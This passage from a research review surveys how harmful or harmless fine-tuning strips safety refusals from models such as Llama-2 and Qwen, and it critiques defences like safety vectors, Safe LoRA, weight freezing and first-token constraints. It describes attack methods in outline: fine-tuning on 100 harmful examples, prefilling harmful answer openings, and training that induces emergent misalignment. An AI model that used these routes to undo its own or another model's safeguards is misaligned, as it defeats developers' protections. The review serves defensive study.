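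In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) applied task arithmetic to safety. They trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with unsafe answers, then subtracted the unsafe copy's weights from the original's to get a safety vector, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$. They preferred this vector to the difference between the chat model's weights and its base model's, which also includes what the chat model learned about being helpful.

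They then fine-tuned the original model on five harmless datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and school mathematics. They added half of the safety vector to each fine-tuned model. They made one vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and used each one for all five datasets. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe on CatQA, their set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories. The original model's share was 2.2%.

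| Fine-tuning data | LoRA: before → after adding the vector | Full fine-tuning: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 36.0% → 15.0% | 28.9% → 7.1% |
| Hindi instructions | 21.2% → 6.2% | 8.0% → 1.3% |
| English instructions | 33.2% → 13.5% | 34.0% → 9.4% |
| Programming | 46.4% → 20.9% | 27.0% → 3.9% |
| Mathematics | 31.1% → 10.5% | 12.9% → 1.8% |

The models kept nearly all of what they had learned, and the largest loss on any task was 1.2 points, on a programming test. DARE, a technique that randomly drops some of the fine-tuning changes (here 30%) and enlarges the rest to compensate, lowered the average for LoRA slightly further, from 13.2% to 12.2%.

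The 100 questions used to make the vector came from CatQA, so tests on other datasets are needed to show that it generalises. On HarmfulQA, whose questions cover topics such as science and history, the vector reduced the average rate of unsafe answers after LoRA training from 18.2% to 5.9%. On 200 AdvBench requests, the rate fell from 29.7% to 10.3%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues computed the vector from English questions, but it also reduced unsafe answers in Vietnamese and Chinese. They translated CatQA and tested the models fine-tuned on Chinese and English instructions. For models trained with LoRA, the vector lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 53.6% to 27.4% in Vietnamese and from 55.1% to 37.8% in Chinese. The original model's rates were 10.2% and 15.3%, so the vector removed about 60% of the increase in Vietnamese and 44% in Chinese, compared with 63% in English for the same two models.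 For full fine-tuning, the figures printed for Chinese match a row of the Vietnamese LoRA results, which looks like a mistake.

One vector therefore reduces many kinds of harm after many kinds of fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain this by assuming that fine-tuning moves a model by the useful task update minus some multiple of the safety vector:

$$\delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} = \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

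If fine-tuning damages safety by moving the weights in the opposite direction to the safety vector, adding the vector back reverses the damage. But the results don't establish this, because a vector that made any model refuse more would produce similar figures even if fine-tuning had damaged safety through completely different weights. Measuring the cosine between each fine-tuning update and the safety vector would test the assumption directly. It would also help to count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, because the task tests would not reveal whether a model had become too cautious.

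### Correcting only some of the layers

Bhardwaj and colleagues add the vector everywhere, whether or not fine-tuning damaged a particular layer. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, try to change only the layers responsible for the damage. For each adapted matrix, they take the difference $V$ between the aligned model and its base model, and compare the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ with a version of it filtered through $V$:

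$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W)$$

Here $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. If the similarity $\rho$ is below a threshold, the method replaces the update with $C\,\Delta W$. It assumes that safety lies along the directions in which alignment changed the model, and that an update is dangerous when it departs from them. Some of the defences that Ponkshe and colleagues criticise assume the opposite, that fine-tuning is dangerous when it moves along those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions are not specific to safety, which is a problem for both approaches.

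Like subspace overlap, the similarity score is the same for an update and its exact opposite, so a high score does not show that an update is safe, although a low score does show that it is unlike the alignment update.

The filter may simply shrink the update rather than select safe directions. It multiplies the part of an update along each direction by the squared size of $V$ in that direction, divided by $\lVert V \rVert_F$. Suppose $V$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with entries of about 0.001, spread evenly over all directions. Then $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is about 4.1, and the filter shrinks every part of the update about a thousandfold, which nearly deletes it. Real differences are spread less evenly, so more of the update could survive along a few directions.

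The results on purely harmful data are what one would expect if filtering deleted the fine-tuning update. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness from 1.058 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5 and lowered its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, from 6.31 to 4.54. Filtering every adapted layer returned both scores almost exactly to their original values, at 1.055 and 6.34.

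Hsu and colleagues also tried an exact projection, $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, in place of $C$. If $V$ is square and has full rank, this formula gives the identity and would leave every update unchanged, yet it lowered harmfulness to 1.18. Either $V$ had less than full rank in these layers, which would be unlike the updates Mukherjee and colleagues measured, or the inverse was numerically imprecise.

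The mixed-data experiment is more informative because filtering could also have removed a useful skill. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 1,000 dialogues to summarise and the same 100 harmful examples. This raised summary quality from 34% to 51% and attack success from 3% to 45%. Filtering only 7 layers, about 11% of those adapted, cut attack success to 9% while summary quality stayed at 50%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they had to filter about 35% of the layers to cut attack success from 21% to 10%. The damage from the harmful examples therefore seems to depend heavily on a minority of layers, at least in Llama-2. Deleting the updates in those layers would show whether the alignment directions contribute anything beyond their use in selecting the layers.

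In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) keep the layer test but change the correction. They train a separate adapter on at most 2,500 examples of harmful requests with safe answers, and average it with the fine-tuned adapter in the layers that fail the test. They therefore use the alignment difference only to identify which layers need repair, and use the new adapter to repair them. In the tests below, they fine-tuned two models on GSM8K mathematics problems. Harm is the share of answers to DirectHarm requests that an automatic judge flagged as unsafe.

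| | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B harm | Qwen-2-7B accuracy | Qwen-2-7B harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.8% | 11.3% | 58.4% | 18.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 78.2% | 28.3% | 70.1% | 25.3% |
| Safety vector | 74.2% | 11.9% | 60.7% | 18.8% |
| Average with the model before fine-tuning | 77.1% | 13.5% | 69.3% | 17.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 74.4% | 22.3% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 72.9% | 8.2% |
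| Safety examples added to the fine-tuning data | 77.4% | 12.5% | 72.7% | 13.7% |

The safety vector did much worse here than in its original tests. It made both models about as safe as they were before fine-tuning, but left them barely better at mathematics, so it had mostly undone the training. How much useful ability it removes depends on the model and the settings.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) proposes averaging the fine-tuned model with the earlier one. This scales down the whole fine-tuning update and assumes nothing about where safety lies. In Llama, it kept three-quarters of the accuracy gain and removed 87% of the added harm. In Qwen, it kept over 90% of the gain and removed all of the added harm. A method meant to find the safety-relevant layers should at least beat these results. Safe LoRA, one such method, kept more accuracy but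 also more harm, so it isn't clearly better.

SafeMERGE beat it on both measures but also used extra safety data. Its models ended up safer than before fine-tuning, so the new adapter must have added safety as well as restored it. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data achieved much of the same benefit and didn't require choosing layers.

The choice of layers does matter, though, because averaging adapters in badly chosen layers can severely reduce accuracy in mathematics. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far fine-tuning had moved them, regardless of direction, Llama's accuracy fell to 42.1%, far below its level before fine-tuning, and harm fell only to 17.4%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would show how much of SafeMERGE's success comes from comparing layers with the alignment update.

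*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) may explain why adding a safety adapter does so little harm to a model's other abilities. It reports that LoRA training on refusals produces an update largely orthogonal to the main directions of the model's existing weights, more so than training on programming or finance. Small subspaces are nearly orthogonal by chance, so the comparison with the other two domains is stronger evidence than the orthogonality itself. Both findings concern only the existing weights, so a safety adapter could still interfere with another adapter.

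### Merging safe models with unsafe ones

Developers also merge models to combine skills, for example a medical model with a programming model. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that these methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. To address this, they generate safety examples and include them in the data used to optimise the merge.

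An unsafe model predictably makes a merged model less safe, because averaging a safe model with an unaligned one halves the alignment update. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) varied how much of the update remained by moving Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B step by step back towards their base models. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell and then levelled off near those of the base models. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% in Qwen. This suggests that alignment had changed how the models respond without removing much of their knowledge.

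Two safety updates can also interfere with each other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, one to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3 and the other to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They then merged the copies, weighting them equally. TIES is a merging method that discards small changes and, where two updates change a parameter in opposite directions, keeps the direction with the larger total magnitude. DARE-TIES first drops some changes at random.

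| Model | Correct harm rating | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merge preserved refusal but lost harm rating. The cosine between the two updates was only 0.011, so opposing directions can't explain the loss. That cosine is far above chance, because two random directions in a model with a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. But only about 0.01% of each update's squared size lies along the other.

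Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the size of the refusal update, which was four to five times as large as the other update in every layer. When the two updates would have changed a parameter in opposite directions, TIES kept the refusal update's sign 73.5% of the time. The refusal update was also trained on about 29 times as many examples. When they repeated the experiment with equal amounts of data, the DARE-TIES merge rated 20.0% of prompts correctly but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The plain average still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly, so the amount of data explains only part of the loss.

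Another explanation is that the two copies learned incompatible answers. For a harmful prompt, one should write a rating and the other a refusal, and a model can't begin its answer with both. Two updates can therefore conflict over the first few words even if they change the model in almost perpendicular directions. The scores also suggest that the merged models often gave no rating, since guessing among four ratings would be right about 25% of the time. The original model scored 0.3%, presumably because it did not use the expected format. So the merged models' lower scores may reflect a failure to write ratings more than a failure to recognise harm. Halving the rating update without adding the refusal update would show how much of the loss comes from the halving rather than from interference between the updates.

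Choudhary and colleagues also searched for the attention heads that each copy needed. Of the model's 104 heads, the rating copy needed 76, the refusal copy needed 63, and they shared 46. That gives an IoU of 0.49, but two random sets of those sizes would also share 46 heads on average. With equal data, each copy needed 62 heads and they shared 36, compared with 37 expected by chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the two safety behaviours favour the same heads. Every merged model still needed about half or more of the rating copy's heads, yet none could do the rating task, so a model can keep relying on many of the same heads after losing the ability they supported.

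### Whether misaligned fine-tunes change a model in the same way

Fine-tuning on bad advice in any of several unconnected domains leads to similar broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. If the fine-tuning updates also pointed in the same direction, one domain's update could help to detect or remove the misalignment that another causes. The most detailed evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studies a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

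Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. Repeating this in four domains gave four subspaces, each with 4 dimensions out of a possible 5,120. Their average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

However, the random baseline is weak. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.80. But the directions common to the reckless–cautious contrast in all four domains were mostly different from those common to the style contrasts, with an overlap of only 0.18, and from those for topic, with an overlap of 0.10.

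Separately trained misaligned models also shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 versus 0.11 for the control. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found something similar in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three misaligned versions, each with its own LoRA adapter, shared three important attention heads, and activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

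These results compare activations, which can match even if the weight updates do not. Suppose medical training adds the update $ua^\top$, which reads a medical feature $a$ and writes an output $u$. Financial training adds $ub^\top$, which reads a financial feature $b$ and writes the same output. If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, the cosine between the two updates is 0, yet both push the model's activations in the same direction.

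In weight space, Nadaf's evidence for a direction specific to misalignment is much weaker. He computed the direction that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and compared it with the first training step on several datasets. The cosine similarity was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary harmless chat, and 0.032 for insecure code with the link between prompts and answers broken. The value for insecure code was far higher than for a random direction (0.000003) but slightly lower than for harmless chat, so this comparison doesn't show a special connection between insecure code and misalignment. When the code was identical and only its stated purpose differed, the insecure version did push harder towards misaligned answers than the educational one, by about 7% of the effect they shared.

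Interventions also worked on activations but not on weights. Removing the subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Applying the same filter to the weight gradients left the rate at 26.6%. However, filtering the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it does not separate that behaviour from the broad misalignment. The pruning by Orgad and colleagues separated the two better, since their models still learned to give the bad advice.

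The tendency towards misalignment also survived three edits that Nadaf made to the weights after fine-tuning. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the activation pattern formed again inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. So even if misaligned models share a direction in their activations, removing it from the weights may not remove the behaviour.

Merging can also test whether these updates have anything in common. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), adding two updates to a model often changes its activations by roughly the sum of the changes each causes alone. If two misaligned models shift their activations in the same direction, averaging their weights should preserve that shift, just as it preserved the shared change in the three-weight example. Averaging would halve any shift specific to medicine or finance.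 Merging several narrowly misaligned models could therefore produce one that is worse at giving bad advice in any one domain but about as broadly misaligned as the originals.

Nadaf's results suggest that this additive picture is incomplete. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains in a single training run produced more broad misalignment than merging separate updates could explain. Training on several domains at once may favour changes that work for all of them, whereas separate runs can produce changes that suit only their own data.

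Misalignment learned on one task also seems to be reversible by training on another. Askin and colleagues found that retraining a misaligned model on good answers restored alignment broadly, even when the good answers came from a different task than the bad ones. As with the single-refusal repair, this could happen even if the different kinds of damage were in different weights. A more direct test would be to take a model trained on bad financial advice and subtract the update produced by training on bad medical advice. Subtracting an update from good medical advice would serve as the control.

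## Fine-tuning with the safety-relevant parameters frozen

Pruning can show that refusals depend on a safety region, but not whether fine-tuning the rest of the model can undo them. The direct test is to freeze the region, fine-tune the model, and count how often it still refuses.

### Freezing up to two-thirds of Llama-2-7B-Chat

Wei and colleagues froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the rest of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the share of plain harmful requests that the model then answered without a refusal phrase.

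| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

When the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples, freezing 67% of the weights lowered attack success from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, freezing 48% made no difference, and freezing 67% lowered attack success only to 89%. In the same group's pruning experiment, removing under 3% of the weights stopped most refusals. Even the smallest frozen set should contain nearly all of those weights, so freezing them was not enough to preserve the refusals.

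Freezing seems to have delayed the damage more than it prevented it. Fine-tuning on 50 examples with 67% of the weights frozen did more damage than fine-tuning on 10 examples with none frozen. If the frozen weights would have accounted for nine-tenths of each training step's effect on refusals, for example, the other weights would need roughly ten times as many steps to do the same damage, and a larger dataset provides more steps.

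A model that can change only a third of its weights will probably learn more slowly whichever third it is, so some of the delay may have nothing to do with safety. Freezing a random 67% of the weights would show how much of the drop from 53% to 23% depends on freezing the safety weights in particular.

This was also an unusually severe test for harmless data. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained the same model for one pass over the whole Alpaca dataset, GPT-4 gave its worst grade to only 16% of the answers. Part of the gap is due to the more lenient standard used here, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, but the training here was probably harsher too. A freezing method that fails this test could still help in gentler fine-tuning.

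### Alternative pathways

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism, a hypothesis they take from earlier work. At least two different things could happen when the safety weights are frozen:

- Fine-tuning could outweigh the refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score, 5, is higher than its compliance score, 2. Freezing every weight behind the refusal score keeps it at 5, but training can still raise the compliance score to 6.
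- Fine-tuning could break the old mechanism somewhere else. Suppose the refusal score is a frozen weight of 5 multiplied by a signal of 1 from an earlier layer. If training lowers the signal to 0.3, the score falls to 1.5, although the frozen weight has not moved.

Only the first of these is a new pathway, but both would produce the figures in the table. One could tell them apart by checking whether the activations that normally precede a refusal still appear when the fine-tuned model is given a harmful request.

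Poppi and colleagues looked for the alternative pathways directly, in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on 100 harmful examples in English, and find the weights that are on the safety lists of all five languages they compare.
2. Freeze those weights in the original model and repeat the fine-tuning.
3. Make new lists from the second fine-tuned model, and again take the weights common to all five.
4. Copy only these new weights into the original model and count violations.

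In Qwen-2, the new set raised the violation rate in English from 0% to 30.5%, almost as much as the old set (31.7%). Full fine-tuning without freezing had raised it to 50.8%. The new set raised the rate about as much as the old one in Italian and Bengali, and somewhat less in Chinese (16.2% compared with 20.0%) and Arabic (17.5% compared with 23.8%).

Poppi and colleagues also report, as part of their evidence, that the new set shares no weights with the frozen one. Their method guarantees this, because a weight that fine-tuning did not change scores zero and cannot reach the top 20%. The violation rate is the informative result, because it could have come out differently.

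The weights common to all five lists made up about 9% of the model before freezing and about 20% after, because the new lists were almost identical. Fine-tuning did similar damage through the new weights, but the comparison used about twice as many of them, so each may have less effect on average.

The second run may also have relied more heavily on weights that the first run had already used, without having to create a new pathway. Poppi and colleagues froze only the weights common to all five lists, which left more than half of the original English list free to change. The replacement set could include many of those weights.

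The experiment also doesn't establish how well freezing works as a defence, because the violation rates are for the copied subset, not the whole model fine-tuned after freezing. It does show that harmful fine-tuning can still succeed by changing other weights when about 9% of the model is frozen, including the weights whose changes had mattered in every language.

### Methods that report better results

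*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes freezing the middle layers it identifies as safety layers. Li and colleagues could not reproduce its method for finding the exact boundary of those layers, so a developer would have to guess which layers to freeze. There is good evidence that refusals need some middle layers, since Orgad and colleagues stopped refusals in Llama by pruning weights in only five of them. But fine-tuning could still change the layers before and after the frozen ones, and changes in either place could undo a refusal.

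*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* describes a related method that separates safety neurons from general-purpose neurons instead of freezing parameters. Zhao and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning damages safety because it changes neurons that serve both refusals and general ability. They found the general-purpose neurons by running their search on Wikipedia text, then taught the model to refuse by training only the safety neurons that were not also general-purpose. Afterwards they fine-tuned the model on the GSM8K mathematics problems, apparently without freezing anything.

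Fine-tuning raised attack success in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 41%, but only to 26% when the extra safety training came first. In Mistral-7B, attack success after fine-tuning was 79% without the extra training and 41% with it. Mathematics accuracy was nearly the same either way. Strengthening all the safety neurons, including the shared ones, helped much less, leaving attack success at 38% in Llama-2 and 72% in Mistral. These results support the idea that refusals are more fragile when they depend on general-purpose neurons, but the experiment did not test whether freezing protects refusals.

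Qi, Wu and colleagues report the strongest safety protection due to freezing itself. Their method, Safety Preserving Adaptation, ranks weights by Expected Safety Impact (ESI) and trains only the 10% with the lowest scores, so it freezes about 90% of the model. They fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen models for 1,000 steps on mathematics, news classification or medical questions.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics accuracy rose from 71.1% to 78.0%. Attack success rose less, from 15.0% to 15.6% on HarmBench and from 30.5% to 32.3% on WildJailbreak. The paper's abstract reports a loss of safety of no more than 1%, but the largest rise in attack success across all the models and tasks was 2.0 percentage points.

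This experiment includes a random control, which the Alpaca test lacks. When Qi, Wu and colleagues trained a random 10% of the weights instead, Llama-3 learned the mathematics about as well (77.8%), but attack success rose to 26.1% on HarmBench and 47.1% on WildJailbreak. Freezing most of the model is therefore not enough to protect it, and the choice of weights made a large difference. A version of Zhao and colleagues' method with the same 10% training budget did little better than the random choice, with attack success rates of 24.6% and 45.3%.

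### Freezing combinations of weights

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that freezing individual weights protects safety poorly because the relevant information is spread over many of them. They change the coordinates in which they describe each weight matrix. First they run harmful prompts with refusals through the model and record the inputs to each layer. They then find the main directions of those inputs, collect them in a matrix $U$, and write the weights as

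$$\widetilde{W} = WU$$

Each entry of $\widetilde{W}$ is a combination of a whole row of ordinary weights. Kim and colleagues freeze the 10% of entries that the loss on refusals is most sensitive to and train the rest.

For example, suppose an output depends on two weights, 3 and 1, and inputs from harmful prompts usually lie along (0.6, 0.8). The output for such an input is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Freezing only the first weight still lets training lower the second to 0, which reduces the output to 1.8. Freezing this combination of the weights instead lets both change, perhaps to 3.8 and 0.4, but only in ways that keep the output at 2.6. With 10% of the entries frozen, over 98% of the ordinary weights can still change, though not independently of one another.

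Kim and colleagues first tested freezing on a Llama-2-7B model with added safety training, which they then fine-tuned on another task. They averaged attack success over plain requests and three kinds of disguised request:

| What was frozen | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of ordinary weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of ordinary weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of ordinary weights | 18.4% |
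| 10% of entries in the new coordinates | 14.7% |

The advantage of freezing in the new coordinates was much smaller in Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K, where ordinary freezing also helped a great deal. Average attack success was 20.8% with nothing frozen, 9.2% with important ordinary weights frozen, and 6.9% with freezing in the new coordinates. Accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0%, respectively.

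A gap of 2.3 points may not mean much, because all the runs used the same random seed and small changes to the method moved the result by similar amounts. For example, freezing 30% of the entries gave 8.1%, which is worse than freezing 10%. Rotating the output coordinates, which adds no information about safety, gave 8.2% or 8.4%, depending on the rotation.

Some of the benefit may also come from the new coordinates rather than from freezing. The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate, so changing the coordinates changes training even when nothing is frozen. This explanation is worth testing because freezing 1% of the entries worked as well as freezing 10% (6.8% compared with 6.9%).

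Fine-tuning did less damage to newer models, so there was less for the method to prevent. It lowered average attack success after fine-tuning from 9.3% to 5.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 3.6% to 2.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 5.4% to 5.0% in Gemma-2-9B-IT.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares the main results. The baseline for the Llama-3 row is a model with a random 90% of its weights frozen, and the other baselines had no protection.

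| Model and fine-tuning data | Protection | Attack success: baseline → protected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 Alpaca examples | Top 67% of weights frozen | 94% → 89% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | Unshared safety neurons trained beforehand | 41% → 26% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | Important ordinary weights frozen | 20.8% → 9.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 10% of entries frozen in new coordinates | 20.8% → 6.9% |
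| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | All but the lowest 10% by ESI frozen | 26.1% → 15.6% |

The most important difference is probably how strongly the training data discourage refusals. A model can get better at school mathematics without changing how it responds to a request for malware, so any loss of safety is a side effect. If freezing blocks the changes that cause this loss, the training objective doesn't reward other changes that would also cause it. Harmful examples directly reward the model for complying, so training will increase compliance by changing whatever weights are still free. Alpaca falls in between, because its instructions are harmless but nearly every answer complies.

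The successes in the table all come from mathematics data, so they are weak evidence about deliberate attacks. Running Safety Preserving Adaptation on the 100 harmful examples that Poppi and colleagues used would be a much harder test.

The studies also measure different kinds of damage. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, it still refused every plain harmful request, with or without freezing, and only disguised ones succeeded. In the Alpaca experiment, training almost eliminated refusals of plain requests. Protecting a model's resistance to disguised requests may be easier than preserving refusals under training that does this much damage.

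Fine-tuning on the same data can weaken safety by very different amounts. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K raised attack success on plain requests to 41%, whereas Kim and colleagues found 0%. The training settings must differ in some important way, and Kim and colleagues may have started from a model with more safety training. That could also explain why Zhao and colleagues' method did so badly in Kim and colleagues' comparison, where it left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an average attack success of 55.3%, compared with 9.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

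How the weights are ranked may also matter. Wei and colleagues rank weights within each row, so freezing the top 70% still leaves 30% of every row trainable, including rows that refusals depend on heavily. The ESI ranking covers the whole model, so it can freeze almost all of a critical matrix and limit training mainly to the weights with the smallest estimated effect on safety.

### Blocking a direction in the weights or in the activations

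Emergent misalignment provides a different test of the same idea. As described above, Nadaf prevented it by removing a persona subspace (the directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one) from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Filtering the same subspace out of the weight gradients had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned with the filter and 26.7% without it. The filter covered the matrices that add each layer's results to the model's activations, so training could not change what these matrices added in the persona directions. The model still learned the bad advice about as well as usual.

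Blocking the weight updates probably failed because the model did not need to learn to write in the persona directions. These directions existed before fine-tuning, and adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. If an existing weight turns feature A into the reckless persona, training can strengthen the persona without changing that weight by making an earlier layer produce more of A. Removing the persona from the activations also blocks this route, because it works regardless of which weights produced the persona.

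The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the runs with filtered activations trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix and those with filtered gradients on only two. Nadaf therefore compares each set of runs with its own baseline and does not treat the two kinds of filtering as the same operation applied in two places.

The filtered weight directions may also have been the wrong ones. Nadaf found that they overlapped with the direction that increases misalignment about as much as expected by chance. He then derived a second set of directions from the weight updates of models that were already misaligned, and barred training from using those. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 when he barred random directions. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the effect on preference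 was not quite statistically significant when each test question was counted once (p = 0.052).

Removing the persona from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. That result is partly due to the measurement, because Nadaf scored both the narrow and the broad behaviour with the same alignment ratings.

The timing and method of the intervention also matter. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model only while it generated answers eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. Removing a direction, unlike steering against it, adds no push for training to counteract.

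### Protecting the first few words

Refusals may be easy to undo through many different weights because they depend heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety alignment mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. On harmful answers, the predictions of aligned Llama and Gemma models differed from those of their base models far more at the first few tokens than later.

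They also tested whether a refusal opening is enough to make an unaligned model safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. In the Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from pretraining how such a sentence usually continues, so alignment training can make them look safe by changing little more than the opening.

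Fine-tuning can reverse this change quickly. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest for the first tokens of the answers, and the predictions for those tokens changed most.

This helps explain why freezing safety weights does so little to protect a model from fine-tuning on harmful data. Training only has to make "Sure" more likely than "I cannot" at the start of an answer. Every layer contributes to that choice, so a small change in almost any part of the model could help change it. This explanation also fits the repair experiments by Zhang, He and colleagues, in which training on a single refusal restored most of a damaged model's refusals.

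Qi, Panda and colleagues propose a defence that constrains the model's output. Their training objective discourages large changes in the probabilities of the first few tokens and leaves later tokens freer to change. They report that this makes safety more persistent under fine-tuning attacks. Unlike freezing, it does not require knowing which weights produce refusals, because it penalises changes to the first few tokens regardless of which weights cause them. Kim and colleagues' method is slightly similar, since it preserves part of what each layer does with typical harmful prompts while allowing the weights to change.

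Constraining the first tokens would probably do much less against emergent misalignment. Bad medical advice can begin with the same words as good advice, so a model could learn to give it without changing its usual openings. A refusal that depends on its first words also remains easy to bypass. When Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, attack success rose from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens. They also trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the models more resistant to several common attacks.

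Studies of such defences also need to grade the whole answer. Kim and colleagues' main measure counts an attack as successful if the answer doesn't begin with a refusal phrase, so a defence that preserves the opening words would score well even if the model went on to provide the harmful information. However, they found a similar advantage when a language model judged the answers.

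## Why updates that begin harmless can drift into safety-sensitive directions

Fine-tuning on harmful data rewards a model for complying with harmful requests, which explains why it would work around frozen weights. It is less clear why fine-tuning on harmless data damages refusals. If refusals depend on 100 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, a random update would have only about one seventy-millionth of its squared length along those directions. An update learned from ordinary instructions should therefore miss them almost entirely.

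Random changes to a model's weights seem harmless at first. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families in random directions, by up to half the size of each layer's weights. The models kept refusing AdvBench requests up to some distance from the original weights, and then refusals collapsed abruptly. The researchers call the safe area around the original weights a safety basin. General ability, by contrast, declined gradually from the start. Counting refusals may explain part of this difference, because the count changes only when the model's preferred answer does, even if the probability of refusing falls steadily.

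When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, each pass over the data moved the model closer to the edge of the safety basin and finally out. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't behave like a random change to the weights. In February 2026, Springer and colleagues proposed that this might be true even of harmless fine-tuning, because it can start in a safe direction and then turn towards a safety-sensitive one.

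### Measuring sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix

Their theory needs a measure of how sharply a model's behaviour changes with its weights, and they use the Fisher information matrix. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $s$ be the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the weights. Then

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[s\,s^\top\right], \qquad \text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

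The average covers prompts that test safety and the aligned model's answers to them. The safety loss measures how far the changed model's answers have moved from the aligned model's, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights.

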